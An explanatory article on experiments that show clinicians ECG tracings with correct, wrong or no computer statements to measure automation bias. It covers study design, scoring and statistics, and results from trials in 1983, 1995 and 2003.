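# Reader experiments that plant wrong computer statements on electrocardiograms

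## What the experiments test

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For a standard 12-lead ECG, a nurse or technician attaches ten electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest, and the machine records voltage differences across the body for about ten seconds. Each of the twelve leads is one of these differences, drawn as a line, and is in effect a view of the heart from one angle. A normal heartbeat appears on the line as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the main pumping chambers activate, and a T wave when the pumping chambers recover. A trained clinician can use the timing and shape of these waves to recognise a disturbed rhythm, a fault in the heart's conduction paths, or ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle. The tracing is the set of lines without any diagnosis.

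Most machines now print a diagnosis with the tracing, so clinicians seldom see a tracing alone. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a standard shared by three American heart organisations, describes how the software reaches that diagnosis. It filters out noise from breathing, muscles and power lines, finds the heartbeats, separates regular beats from stray ones, and builds a typical beat for each lead. Then it marks where each wave begins and ends, measures heights and durations, and turns the measurements into diagnoses. For this last step, some programs use fixed rules, such as limits on wave height or interval length, and others use statistical methods that depend on a database of documented cases. The software produces a set of numbers, such as the heart rate, and a line or two of text called the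 computer statement, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "anterior infarct". The statement appears almost instantly, so it is usually on the page before anyone has looked at the waves.

The same standard requires a physician to check every such statement, partly because errors can arise in the recording. A chest electrode two centimetres out of place can be enough to cause an important diagnostic error, and different machines can measure the same signal differently enough to change the diagnosis. The software also misreads good recordings. Estimates of how often range from a median of about 9% of tracings, in a test of 15 programs that Kligfield and colleagues cite, to about 39% of 526 patients in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025). In the 15-program test, the median share correct was 96.0% for cardiologists and 91.3% for the software.

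So the safeguard is a person who reads the tracing with the computer's answer already in view. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-interpreted electrocardiograms*, warn that inexperienced physicians may miss the software's mistakes and accept its diagnosis uncritically, and that patients may then undergo useless tests or dangerous treatment. If seeing the computer's statement makes its errors harder to notice, the safeguard is weaker than it appears, and finding out how much weaker requires measurement.

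### Why hospital records are not enough

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 computer statements from 2011 to 2023 at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles with the final reports that physicians signed. The physicians had changed 31.3% of the statements. This figure includes any difference in the text, so a reworded line counts as much as a reversed diagnosis. Physicians changed some diagnoses much more often than average. For example, they removed "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it.

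The other two thirds of the reports, which were left unchanged, don't show whether physicians trusted the computer or trusted it too much. An unchanged report can come from a physician who worked through the tracing and reached the same conclusion or from one who glanced at the printed line and signed, and the file looks identical either way.

The trends in the data have the same problem. The share of changed reports went from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, while the hospital moved to newer versions of the software. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm improved, which is plausible, but physicians who had grown used to the software and checked it less would leave the same trail. Physicians with under 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. Perhaps the junior ones deferred more. Or perhaps they read easier tracings, or cared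 less about wording. (Among the most senior, with over 36 years, the figure was back down to 28.4%, which fits no simple story about experience.)

Records are more informative when someone has checked which computer statements were wrong. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) reports such a check for 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region. The software had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two related rhythm disorders, in all of them, and it was wrong about 89. Physicians left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients were inappropriately treated with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots.

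The 40% figure (36 of 89) does not measure the statement's influence. People may well misread a tracing that the software misreads, and some of those physicians could have diagnosed atrial fibrillation from the waves alone.

Asking clinicians what they do doesn't help much either. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 clinicians in the United Kingdom, and most distrusted the computer statement. Several said their teachers had told them to ignore it, and a few said they compare it with their own findings. One remembered a monitor that displayed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, when the clinician could find no sign of one on the tracing, and said, "I was terrified." The statement plainly affected this clinician despite the disagreement. Readers who mean to ignore the statement at the top of the page will often have read it already.

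None of these sources shows how the same clinician would have read the same tracing without seeing the computer's statement, because nobody makes that unaided reading in ordinary work.

### Three conditions

These experiments test how a computer statement affects the accuracy of clinicians, here called readers, who interpret electrocardiograms. The experimenters collect tracings with a reference diagnosis, which is treated as the true answer, usually because one or more cardiologists have settled on it. Readers then interpret the tracings under three conditions: with no computer statement, with a correct one, and with a planted wrong statement, which the experimenters know to be wrong and show on purpose. If the tracings and readers are otherwise comparable, a difference in accuracy greater than chance would produce comes from the statement.

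The same method can test other information that comes with an ECG. Davies, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation*, used it to study the patient's history. Their 31 participants read nine tracings twice, once with a short history and once without. Half the design ran in the opposite order so that practice and tiredness would not favour either condition. They used the same tracings in both conditions because an earlier experiment had attached histories to only some tracings, which left open whether the history or the tracing made the difference. However, readers can remember a tracing from the first round. Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, avoided exact repeats. They gave 22 cardiologists 40 pairs of clinically similar tracings,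 one of each pair with a computer reading and one without, so their comparison depends on how well the pairs were matched.

A plain with-or-without comparison has a further limit if the statements are a mixture of right and wrong ones. Help from the correct statements and harm from the wrong ones partly cancel, and a small average difference may hide large effects in both directions. Hence the third condition, and two separate measures:

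- The **rise** is accuracy with a correct statement minus accuracy unaided, on the same tracings.
- The **fall** is accuracy unaided minus accuracy with a wrong statement, on the same tracings.

Suppose readers get 60% of tracings right unaided, 80% with a correct computer statement and 45% with a wrong one. Correct statements then raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, and wrong ones lower it by 15. Without the unaided condition, an experimenter would see only the 35-point gap between 80% and 45%, and could not tell how much of it, if any, came from wrong statements lowering accuracy.

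The measures are valid only if they compare readers' accuracy with and without the computer statements on the same tracings. Suppose the experimenters plant wrong statements mostly on difficult tracings, which readers get right only 45% of the time even unaided. If accuracy on those tracings were compared with the unaided average of 60% over the whole collection, it would appear to fall by 15 points even though the statements had no effect.

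At one extreme, a reader who ignores the computer's statement has a rise and a fall of zero. At the other, a reader who always copies it scores 100% when it is correct and 0% when it is wrong. If that reader would have scored 60% alone, the rise is 40 points and the fall is 60. Both changes come from the same habit, so an experiment that reports only one of them describes the reader incompletely.

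### Agreeing with a wrong statement

A third measure, the **wrong-agreement rate**, is the share of wrong statements whose diagnosis the reader also gives. It is the most intuitive measure and the easiest to misuse.

In a hypothetical case, a tracing shows a normal rhythm made irregular by some early beats. The planted wrong statement is "atrial fibrillation", a disorder that also makes the rhythm irregular. One hundred clinicians read the tracing without a statement, forget it completely, and then read it again with the wrong statement printed on top.

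| Diagnosis the reader gives | Readings with no statement | Readings with the wrong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm with early beats (true) | 60 | 45 |
| Atrial fibrillation (false, and the same as the statement) | 25 | 45 |
| Some other diagnosis (false) | 15 | 10 |

The 45% wrong-agreement rate in the right-hand column overstates how many clinicians the statement misled, because 25 of the 100 called the electrocardiogram atrial fibrillation without the statement. On the simplest reading of the table, the statement accounts for the 20 additional agreements. Five of these correspond to readers who were already wrong and switched to a different error. The other 15 correspond to lost correct answers, which make up the 15-point fall in accuracy.

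These are net figures. If the printed diagnosis made a few readers suspicious and they moved away from atrial fibrillation, then more than 20 others must have moved towards it. Checking this requires comparing each reader's answers across conditions, not just the totals.

The Swedish figure of 36 uncorrected errors in 89 is roughly a wrong-agreement rate. The Swedish data lack the left-hand column, so nobody can work out the fall.

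These experiments bear on **automation bias**, the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own checking, including when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation research to later work on clinical decision support. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on automation. Identifying over-reliance requires a baseline. Agreement with the computer does not provide one, because the 25 unaided readers who saw atrial fibrillation had not relied on a machine.

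A genuine fall in accuracy can establish that a statement influenced readers' answers, and by how much, but not how it did so. One clinician may copy the statement without looking at the waves. Another may look carefully with the suggested diagnosis in mind and take an ambiguous wave as support for it. The first case is automation bias in the strict sense and the second is closer to persuasion, but each lowers the score by one correct answer. Accuracy is also a fairly coarse measure. Davies and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes and found that a patient history changed how people moved their gaze over the waveform, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

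### Percentage points and percentages

Some published figures give a change in percentage points and others give it as a relative change, so the same result can appear as very different numbers. In the invented case, accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. That is a fall of 15 percentage points, or a relative decrease of 25%, because 15 is a quarter of 60. An author who counts errors instead can report a rise from 40% to 55%, which is a relative increase of 37.5%.

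*Augmentation or erosion* reports a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the share of correct ratings among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% when the on-screen suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. That is a drop of 59.9 percentage points, or 75% in relative terms, and the error rate almost quadrupled. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a drop of 36.8 points, or 45%. These figures don't include a comparison with unaided reading, so the 59.9 points combine the gain from correct suggestions and the loss from wrong ones in unknown proportions.

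The rise and fall in accuracy are always in percentage points because these, unlike relative percentages with different starting values, can be added, subtracted and weighted across conditions. Converting a relative figure to points requires the starting accuracy. For example, a "25% decrease" is 15 points from 60%, but 22.5 points from 90%.

### The main experiments

- **1995:** Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, ran a randomised trial in which 40 primary care physicians judged ten written cases with ECGs.
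- **2003:** Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, tested residents, who are doctors in specialist training.
- **2009:** Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a single ECG, with or without a wrong statement.
- **2017 to 2018:** In the Brno experiment, which *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* (2017) describes, 30 junior doctors read 100 tracings in three phases.
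- **2019:** A chest-pain experiment put invented certainty scores beside the computer's diagnosis.

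## Building the experiment: tracings, wrong statements, readers and scoring

### Tracings and the reference diagnosis

An experimenter begins by collecting tracings and deciding the right answer for each. The second step is hard because experts often disagree. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis in which cardiologists had a median accuracy of 74.9%, though such figures depend heavily on the tracings and on how strict the marking is. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians' first readings agreed on only 71% of the ECGs.

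Using a single cardiologist is the simplest way to get reference diagnoses, but that person's mistakes then count as correct answers. The Brno experimenters used a consensus of three experienced cardiologists. For *SPICED-ACS*, their 2019 chest-pain experiment, Knoery, Bond and colleagues relied on one cardiologist who applied published European criteria. A second cardiologist and an ECG specialist then checked the answers in a pilot, and the team replaced disputed tracings until everyone agreed. Experimenters can also use tracings that already have diagnoses. For *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) took 20 from ECG Wave-Maven, an online collection. This saves a panel's time, but some readers may have practised on the same collection.

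An error in the reference diagnosis distorts the results in a way that is hard to detect afterwards. Suppose the panel calls a tracing normal and the planted statement is "atrial fibrillation", but the patient really has atrial fibrillation. Readers who follow the statement are right, but the experimenters count them as misled, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy from wrong statements. The rise from correct statements can also be exaggerated, if a supposedly correct statement repeats the panel's mistake and readers adopt it. The panel should also work without seeing any computer statement. Otherwise the statement may sway the panel, and the reference diagnosis will already reflect the influence that the experimenters want to measure.

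Using only clear-cut tracings makes the reference diagnoses more reliable. Viljoen, Millar and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, tested whether a short patient history helps trainees, using 25 tracings that three specialists considered unequivocal examples. However, readers are probably most open to suggestion when the waves are ambiguous, so such tracings could make computer statements look less influential than they are. Easy tracings also limit how much accuracy can improve, since readers who score 95% unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points. A mixture of easy and hard tracings is safer, with enough of each to analyse separately.

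Experimenters have to remove whatever the machine printed on the tracings before showing them to anyone. In Brno they removed the interval measurements as well as the diagnoses, because a very long interval, for example, can reveal the diagnosis.

### Sources and types of wrong statement

The most realistic wrong statements are the software's own. An experimenter can run tracings through an ECG machine, find the ones it misread and keep the text exactly as printed. This requires many tracings. If the software is wrong on 9% of them, finding 25 errors means checking about 280. Some patients' tracings are also more likely to be misread. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports more errors in patients over 60, and the software's false diagnoses of ischaemia were associated with body mass index and with enlarged heart chambers that it had missed. Tracings that are difficult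 for the software may also be difficult for people, so a set chosen for its genuine errors is likely to be hard to read.

Invented errors avoid this problem because experimenters can attach them to any tracing. They can write one correct and one wrong statement for every tracing and decide later which reader sees which. But an invented error may be implausible, and if no machine would give that diagnosis for those waves, the experiment measures how readers respond to nonsense. Experimenters can reduce this risk by choosing a mistake that software or unaided readers have made on a similar tracing, and by copying the software's phrasing. Knoery and colleagues note that machines often hedge with words such as "possible", "probable" or "consider". If the hedges appear only on the wrong statements, an alert reader can learn to spot those statements without looking at the waves.

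Wrong statements differ in how far they are from the truth. A **near-miss error** names something that resembles the true diagnosis, and an **absurd error** is one that a competent reader can reject at a glance. They also differ in direction: a **false-alarm error** reports a disease that is absent, and a **missed-disease error** leaves out one that is present. These invented examples combine the two distinctions:

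| | Near-miss | Absurd |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | "Atrial fibrillation" on a normal rhythm with many early beats | "Ventricular fibrillation", a chaotic rhythm that causes collapse, on a clean normal tracing |
| Missed disease | "Nonspecific changes" on a subtle heart attack | "Normal ECG" on an obvious heart attack |

Readers often agree with wrong statements that are close to the correct reading, partly because many would make the same mistake unaided. Absurd statements reduce readers' accuracy slightly, and they may also make readers suspicious of later statements. An average over both kinds depends on how many of each the experimenters included, so they should report results for each kind separately.

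The direction of the error changes the reader's task. To reject a false alarm, the reader has to look for the reported abnormality and conclude that it isn't there. A missed-disease error gives the reader nothing to look for and may lead them to stop looking. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, software made both kinds of mistake about equally often. Of 193 misread tracings, 58% had a missed finding and 57% had a false one, so some had both.

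When software misses a disease, it may print a statement that gives no diagnosis. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes an earlier test on 200 ECGs recorded by ambulance crews. The software recognised only 58 of 100 STEMI heart attacks, though it raised no false alarms on the other 100 tracings. The most common statements on the attacks it missed were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". An experimenter who prints "normal ECG" on every missed heart attack is therefore testing a stronger and rarer error than clinicians usually meet, at least with that software.

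### How many statements are wrong, and what readers believe

With 50 tracings and a 9% error rate, each reader sees four or five wrong statements, too few for a precise estimate of the fall. At 50%, the rate used in Brno, each reader sees 25. But readers who keep finding mistakes may stop trusting the statements, and the fall is then measured in readers who have become wary. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice.

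Cabitza and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the first five pieces of advice correct. Their 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 tracings with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on 70% of them. Starting with only correct advice means that wrong advice can appear only later in the session, when readers are more practised and perhaps more tired. A separate warm-up set, left out of the analysis, would build trust and still let experimenters place errors anywhere in the main set.

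Experimenters also have to decide what to tell readers about the statements, and the published choices vary a good deal:

- In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists heard that marks on chest X-rays came from an AI system that flagged 80% of abnormal cases and left 80% of normal ones unflagged. The percentages were true, but the experimenters had placed the marks by hand to achieve them.
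- The readers in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* knew that their set contained extra cancers, but not how many.
- Cabitza and colleagues told participants that the AI system had generated the explanations printed with its advice. A cardiologist had written them.

Readers who know that half the statements are wrong have good reason to check each one, so their accuracy will probably fall less than that of clinicians who trust the machine. Readers who are told nothing bring the trust they have from work, which is closer to normal practice but varies from person to person. A false description of the source can make trust more uniform, but an ethics committee has to approve the deception and the experimenters should explain it afterwards. The published account should include the exact wording of what readers were told. If wrong statements and hard tracings are spread evenly over the session,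 experimenters can compare the fall in accuracy early and late. A smaller fall later on may mean that readers have realised that some statements are wrong.

### Separate groups or a crossover

The simplest design gives each group of readers one condition, as in the 2009 trial with residents. Nobody reads a tracing twice, so there is no earlier answer to remember. Randomisation evens out differences in skill between the groups on average, but with 15 people in each, one group can easily be stronger by chance, and the difference will look like an effect of the statement.

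In a crossover, each reader interprets the same tracings in several conditions, so differences in skill between readers affect every condition equally. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found this design in 12 (41.4%) of the studies of machine-learning advice it covered. *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* used the usual form. Readers interpreted 340 X-ray examinations, half with AI output and half without, then read them all again at least four weeks later with the halves swapped.

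Swapping the order in this way is called **counterbalancing**. If half the readings in each session have a statement and half don't, practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Viljoen and colleagues did not counterbalance. Their participants read all 25 tracings without a history and then immediately reread them with one, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The chest X-ray experiment also used a fixed order, with the aided session always first, so any benefit from practice would have gone to the unaided readings and made the marks seem less helpful.

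The **washout interval** is the gap between sessions, meant to let readers forget the cases. In the studies covered by the *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, the shortest interval was two to six hours and the longest was two months. The review cites a recommendation of at least two weeks, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that at least a month is common in radiology. Readers' standards for making a diagnosis can shift over the months, so a longer interval is not always better. People tend to remember difficult cases longest, and those may be the cases where a computer statement matters most.

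Whatever readers do remember causes **carry-over**, which counterbalancing does not cancel. A reader who first sees a tracing unaided may recall the answer and stick to it when a wrong statement appears later, which makes accuracy with the wrong statement too high. A reader who sees the wrong statement first may recall it during the later unaided reading, which makes unaided accuracy too low. In both cases, the fall in accuracy looks too small. The same reasoning applies to the rise, so memory tends to pull both measures towards zero. One check is to analyse the first session alone, before anyone has seen a tracing twice. A much larger effect there would suggest carry-over, although having less data makes the comparison less precise.

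Another solution is to rotate the conditions so that nobody sees a tracing twice. With 60 tracings and three groups of readers, the plan looks like this:

| | Tracings 1–20 | Tracings 21–40 | Tracings 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No statement | Correct statement | Wrong statement |
| Group B | Correct statement | Wrong statement | No statement |
| Group C | Wrong statement | No statement | Correct statement |

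Every tracing appears in all three conditions, but different people read it in each. A group of unusually strong readers doesn't distort the result much, because its members contribute equally to all three conditions. Every tracing needs both a correct and a wrong statement, so in practice the researchers have to invent many of the statements.

Cabitza and colleagues compared two further arrangements. One group wrote a diagnosis before seeing the advice and could then revise it, while the other saw the advice together with the tracing. With the first arrangement, researchers get an unaided and an aided reading within minutes, with no washout period, and can see who changed their mind. But a reader who has already written down an answer is in a different position from one who sees a diagnosis at the top of the page, and Cabitza and colleagues report that the order significantly affected overall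 accuracy. Computer statements are usually on the ECG from the start, so showing the statement with the tracing is closer to ordinary practice.

Carry-over can also occur between different tracings. A reader may grow more trusting after ten useful statements, or learn to ignore them after several bad ones, and may read new tracings differently as a result. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They show mathematically that, if results steadily improve or worsen with exposure, switching assistance on and off from case to case gives a biased estimate of what would happen if people always had it. For instance, if reliance builds gradually, readers who see statements on half their tracings will not become as reliant as readers who see them on all.

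Their remedy is to give some people assistance throughout, give others none, and start or stop it for the rest at staggered times. This separates the immediate effect of assistance from the effect of habit, but it needs more participants for the same precision. A small experiment can at least put the unaided readings in a separate block. Correct and wrong statements still have to be mixed, since readers would soon notice a block in which every statement was wrong.

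### Why each tracing needs its own comparison

Some tracings are far harder to read than others. Without a patient history or a computer statement, the residents whom Viljoen and colleagues tested recognised a heart attack in the front wall of the heart 96.3% of the time, but hyperkalaemia, a high level of potassium in the blood, only 53.7% of the time.

If wrong statements fall mostly on the hard tracings, a gap like this can pass for the influence of the statements. Suppose the software is right about 50 easy tracings and wrong about 50 hard ones:

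| Tracings | Statement | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with the statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | Correct | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| 50 hard | Wrong | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Gap between the rows | | 30 points | 50 points | |

Wrong statements lowered accuracy by 10 points. Comparing only the readings with statements, 90% against 40%, may suggest a fall of 50 points, but 30 of those points were there before any statements were printed and would have remained if every reader had ignored the statements.

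Comparing within each row solves this problem but leaves a smaller one. The 10-point rise occurred on easy tracings and the 10-point fall on hard ones, so the table doesn't show what a wrong statement would do on an easy tracing. To find out, the experimenters have to plant wrong statements on easy tracings too, as in the rotating plan.

Published experiments have this problem. A cardiologist wrote explanations for Cabitza and colleagues, and none of the 5 for simple cases was wrong or off the point, compared with 4 of 9 for cases of medium complexity and 4 of 6 for difficult ones. An unadjusted comparison of readings with right and wrong explanations therefore also compares easier cases with harder ones. In the certainty-score experiment by Knoery and colleagues, the control tracings, which had no score, were different from the tracings with a score.

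### Scoring the answers

Readers can write a diagnosis in their own words or choose from a list. Free text is closer to ordinary work and shows what readers think of unprompted, but someone has to decide which answers count as correct. Davies and colleagues accepted "AF" for atrial fibrillation and rejected "arrhythmia", which is true but too vague to act on. A multiple-choice test avoids that judgement, but it lists the right answer among the options for every reader, including those given no computer statement. With four diagnoses to choose from, a random guess is right 25% of the time. Viljoen and colleagues added a fifth option, "I am not sure what the answer is", so that readers didn't have to guess, though a wrong guess lost them no marks.

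The answer format should be the same in every condition. The Brno readers wrote out a diagnosis when they had no computer statement. When they had a single statement, they could confirm it or dismiss it and write their own diagnosis. Confirming takes less effort than writing, so the answer sheet itself may have encouraged agreement.

Experimenters must also decide whether to give partial credit. In *Competency in electrocardiogram interpretation*, graders gave 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a partially correct one and 2 for a correct one. This keeps information that a right-or-wrong mark loses, but it can hide the effect of near-miss errors. If the true diagnosis is atrial flutter and the planted statement is "atrial fibrillation", a reader who copies the statement might get half marks. The experimenters should fix the scoring rule before they see any answers, and should record each reader's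 diagnosis as well as the mark. Without the diagnoses, they cannot calculate a wrong-agreement rate or find how often unaided readers make the same mistake.

The graders in that study were also blinded, and two of them scored every ECG independently. In an experiment with planted statements, graders most need to be blinded to which statement the reader saw, because knowing it was wrong may make them harsher or more generous with a vague answer. Typing all the answers into one shuffled list, without the statements, prevents this.

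An accuracy score counts a harmless slip the same as a missed heart attack. The Brno graders therefore used four grades: correct, almost correct, incorrect and "dangerously incorrect". The last was for mistakes that could deprive a patient of urgent treatment or lead to treatment for a disease the patient didn't have. This grade is closer to what matters for patients, but it depends on the graders' guesses about what would happen next, and there may be too few dangerous errors for a precise comparison.

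Experimenters can instead ask readers how they would treat the patient. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, the wrong statement made residents more likely to recommend a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, but had no detectable effect on how they read the tracing. An experiment that scored only the diagnosis would have missed this. A treatment question needs a patient history as well as a tracing, and the history also influences the answers.

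### Counting readings that are not independent

Thirty readers with 50 tracings each produce 1,500 readings, but these contain less information than 1,500 readings each made by a different person. A reader who is poor at recognising heart attacks will misread many of the tracings that show one, and after the first few mistakes, the rest add little information.

The **design effect** expresses how much information is lost. If each reader makes *m* readings, it is

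1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two readings by the same person. It is 0 if knowing how a reader did on one tracing is no help in predicting the next, and 1 if each reader gets either everything right or everything wrong. Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the effective number, meaning the number of independent readings that would be equally informative.

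With 50 tracings each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,500 readings carry about as much information as 1,500 / 5.9 ≈ 254 independent ones. If average accuracy is 60%, an analyst who treats all 1,500 readings as independent will report a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 6. The usual sign of this mistake is a very small p-value from a modest number of readers.

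More tracings barely help once each reader has a good number of them:

| Readers | Tracings each | Total readings | Effective readings (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 254 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 508 |

With 30 readers and this correlation, the effective number can never pass 300, however many tracings they read.

The formula applies to the average accuracy of a group, or to a comparison between separate groups. It is too pessimistic for a crossover, because each reader's general skill affects every condition and cancels out when one condition is subtracted from another. The variation in how strongly the statements affect different readers remains. A simple analysis that accounts for this gives each reader one score per condition and compares the pairs of scores. Viljoen and colleagues did this with total test scores, and had estimated beforehand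 that they needed 165 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 7% difference.

The design effect, as calculated here, accounts only for the correlation between readings by the same reader. Readings of the same tracing are also correlated, because some wrong statements are much more persuasive than others. Suppose the falls on five tracings, each with a wrong statement, are 40, 20, 10, 5 and 0 points, an average of 15. Even if thousands of people had taken part, so that each of the five figures was exact, the 95% margin for the average fall on other tracings of the same kind would be about 20 points either way. Reducing that margin would require more tracings.

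Analysts usually handle both sources of variation with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average effect of the statements while allowing readers to differ in skill and tracings in difficulty. The model should also let the effect of a wrong statement vary between readers and between tracings, because otherwise its margins of error can still be too narrow. Estimating that variation requires a reasonable number of both readers and tracings. The 2009 trial with residents used a single tracing, so no model can estimate from it how much the effect differs between tracings.

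## The first trials: physicians in 1995 and residents in 2003

Researchers measured the influence of computer statements well before 1995. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted the ECGs of 180 patients, first without the computer's report and then with it. The reference diagnoses came from evidence other than the ECG, so they could not repeat an ECG panel's mistakes. When only high-probability diagnoses were counted, the readers' average accuracy rose from 54% without the report to 62% with it.

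The computer was correct in 76% of cases, so readers who simply copied it would have gained 22 percentage points. They gained only 8, so they must have failed to follow much of its correct advice. The average doesn't show whether they also accepted wrong advice. If accuracy was unchanged in the cases where the computer was wrong, it must have risen by about 10.5 points where the computer was correct. If it fell by 30 points where the computer was wrong, it must have risen by about 20 in the other cases. Readers also always did the aided reading second, so part of the gain may have come from looking twice.

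### Forty physicians and ten written cases

Hillson and colleagues used separate groups to avoid the second look. Their 40 readers were family physicians and general internists from clinics in or near Minneapolis and St Paul. All of them judged the same ten written cases, each based on a real patient visit and accompanied by an ECG. Half the physicians received the ECGs with computer reports and half without.

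Physicians who had the reports agreed more often with the clinical diagnosis from the original visit. The improvement was largest in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it, probably because a rare diagnosis is easier to recognise on the page than to think of unprompted. The benefit therefore depended heavily on the mix of cases, and might have been much smaller with ten everyday diagnoses.

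The physicians who saw the computer's reports were also more likely to give diagnoses that matched the reports, including when the reports were wrong. The group without reports read the same ECGs, so the extra agreement is evidence that the reports influenced the readers.

It does not measure lost accuracy, since some physicians may only have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but no percentages, so it can't be used to compare their size with those in later trials.

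A trial of this size could detect only large changes in accuracy. Twenty physicians reading ten cases each make 200 judgements per group. If the correlation between two judgements by the same physician was 0.1, as in the earlier design effect example, those 200 were equivalent to about 105 independent judgements. At an average accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about plus or minus 13 points. If, say, three of the ten reports were wrong, the margin for those reports alone would be about 19 points.

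Hillson and colleagues also found that physicians with reports spent an average of 15 seconds less on each ECG, a 25% decrease, which implies a drop from roughly 60 seconds to 45. They should have taken longer if they had first read the tracing as usual and then checked the report against it, so the report probably replaced some of that reading.

A physician who sees a correct computer diagnosis can go straight to the waves that would confirm it, and may save 15 seconds without missing anything. Another may save time by no longer looking once the report seems plausible. An average over all ten cases can't distinguish these two habits, but separate times for right and wrong reports would help. If readers slowed down when the report was wrong, they were probably noticing a conflict, even if they didn't always resolve it correctly.

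### From averages to separate effects

Two later experiments compared readings with and without computer reports. Brailer and colleagues used 1,745 of the 1,760 readings they collected from cardiologists. Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001), in *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, asked ten junior doctors in an accident and emergency department to read 50 ECGs each, 25 with reports and 25 without. Two experienced clinicians provided the reference.

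Goodacre and colleagues wanted to know whether the computer reports could reduce errors, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to leave them switched on. An average over right and wrong reports is the correct measure for that decision, provided the reports in the experiment are wrong about as often as those in the hospital. The average becomes less useful when the software or the patients change. Ten readers is also a small sample, however many ECGs each one reads.

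Tsai and colleagues separated the right computer statements from the wrong ones and compared each group with unaided readings. They used a randomised two-period crossover with internal medicine residents and scored each **finding** separately. A finding is a single item in an ECG interpretation, such as the rhythm or a sign of an old heart attack, and one tracing can have several.

| | Without the statement | With the statement | Change in points |
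|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 |
| Accuracy where the statement was correct | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 |
| Accuracy where the statement was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 (p = 0.131) |
| Agreement with the wrong statement | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 (p < 0.0001) |

The rise is 15.0 points and the fall is 8.4. One can calculate a break-even error rate from these two numbers, with some complications described below.

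The residents' unaided readings show whether the wrong statements were placed on harder electrocardiograms. In this trial they were on slightly easier ones. Without any statement, the residents got 56.7% right where the computer was wrong and 53.1% where it was correct. With the statements, they got 48.3% and 68.1% right, a gap of 19.8 points. That gap understates the statements' effect, which is the 15.0-point rise with correct statements plus the 8.4-point fall with wrong ones, or 23.4 points. In the earlier invented example, comparing only the aided readings greatly overstated the effect.

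### The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant

The 8.4-point fall has a p-value of 0.131, which means that if there were no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 13 times in 100. A result is usually called significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100.

The p-value also gives a rough idea of the margin of error. Under the usual normal approximation, p = 0.131 corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. One standard error is then about 5.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a gain of about 2.5. (This is a reconstruction from rounded figures, so the ends are approximate.)

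That interval includes both no effect and a fall larger than the 15.0-point rise with correct statements. The trial therefore doesn't establish that wrong statements reduce accuracy, but it certainly doesn't establish that they are harmless, and its best single estimate is still a fall of 8.4 points. It also doesn't show that correct statements help more than wrong ones hurt, because the 6.6-point difference between the two estimates is well within the uncertainty of the fall alone.

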